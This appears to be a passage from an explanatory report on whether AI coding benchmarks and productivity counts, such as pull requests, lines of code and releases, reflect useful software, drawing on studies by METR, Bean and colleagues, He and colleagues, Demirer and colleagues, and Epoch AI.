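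METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The study updates an earlier one in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The newest model in the updated study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for models from late 2026.

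### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Most benchmarks never get a check like METR's. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of it. About 78% defined the ability they claimed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

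Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a score of 75% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way from the choice of tasks alone. A developer who picks a model because it scored 76% instead of 75% may therefore be relying on a difference due to chance.

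The review covers benchmarks published up to 2024. It shows that the evidence for their validity is weak, but not that they are invalid. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes using benchmark scores to test whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and those scores should agree less closely with scores for unrelated abilities. This can expose a benchmark that measures something else, but not an error that all the benchmarks share. If no coding benchmark measured whether people could maintain the code, the scores could agree perfectly and still overstate how useful a model was.

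### From more code to more useful software

A company that measures what its programmers produce with AI, instead of using benchmarks, still has to choose a proxy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a public goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

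Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their cautious estimate was that adopting the tools increased output by about 46%. The rest of the rise affected everyone at once, so it could have come from AI or something else.

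A target like this gives staff a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both rose. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

Review, which wasn't part of the target, suffered. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The study didn't measure how well they find faults, so it's unclear whether this change is a loss.

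The flat rate of reversals is only mildly reassuring, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change. The rate also doesn't measure whether code that works today will be hard to modify next year. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect at stages closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. For each count, the table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and something the count leaves out.

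| Measure | Change after adoption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | Whether a shorter program would do the same job |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | How much each one matters |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Whether anyone reviewed them carefully |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Whether the developer finished them |
| Releases | 1.3 times | How much each one improves, and whether anyone uses it |

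Demirer and colleagues explain the decline down the table by the stages that still need people. From their estimates, they calculate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with equal weights, where *C* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, the output of a stage is

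[(*C*^−3 + *H*^−3)/2]^(−1/3).

If both start at 1 and AI raises *C* to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by just 26%, because reviewing, testing and deciding what to release would take as long as before.

Counting releases may account for part of the decline. A team that publishes monthly updates makes 12 releases a year no matter how much it puts into each one, so the count can understate progress, just as a count of lines overstates it.

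The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, like the products in the study by He and colleagues. Use is a better sign of value than the number of releases, but it has the same weakness as return visits to ChatGPT, since people can spend hours on an app that does them no good.

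### How closely scores follow ability

Higher benchmark scores still reflect some real improvement. In METR's study, the share of tasks on which models passed the tests rose by roughly 28 percentage points a year, estimated from the number of patches that passed and the models' release dates. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly, or by about 18 points a year. So around two thirds of the improvement on the benchmark also appeared as code that maintainers would accept.

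The true proportion could easily be higher. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference between the two trends shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. METR also found that the acceptance rate missed some improvement. Claude Opus 4's code was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were now due to poor style in code that passed the tests, rather than to failing the tests.

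Evidence from working programmers is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on developers' output tracked the launches of major models, which suggests that better models helped people get more done. A study by He and colleagues at one company found no additional gain for AI users over non-users after any of three major releases. By then, few developers there were working without AI, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect.

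A benchmark can also track ability well for years and then stop. Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. When models score between 30% and 70%, these tasks hardly affect the ranking. Once the best models score above 90%, a 2-point difference between them may reflect how they handle the faulty tasks.

Developers can check how closely a score tracks useful work by asking maintainers to judge a random sample of a model's patches. They have to repeat the check for each new model, because the old results describe models that people have stopped using. METR expects that maintainers may also judge code differently as AI writes and reviews more of it. If they do, acceptance rates from different periods would not be directly comparable.
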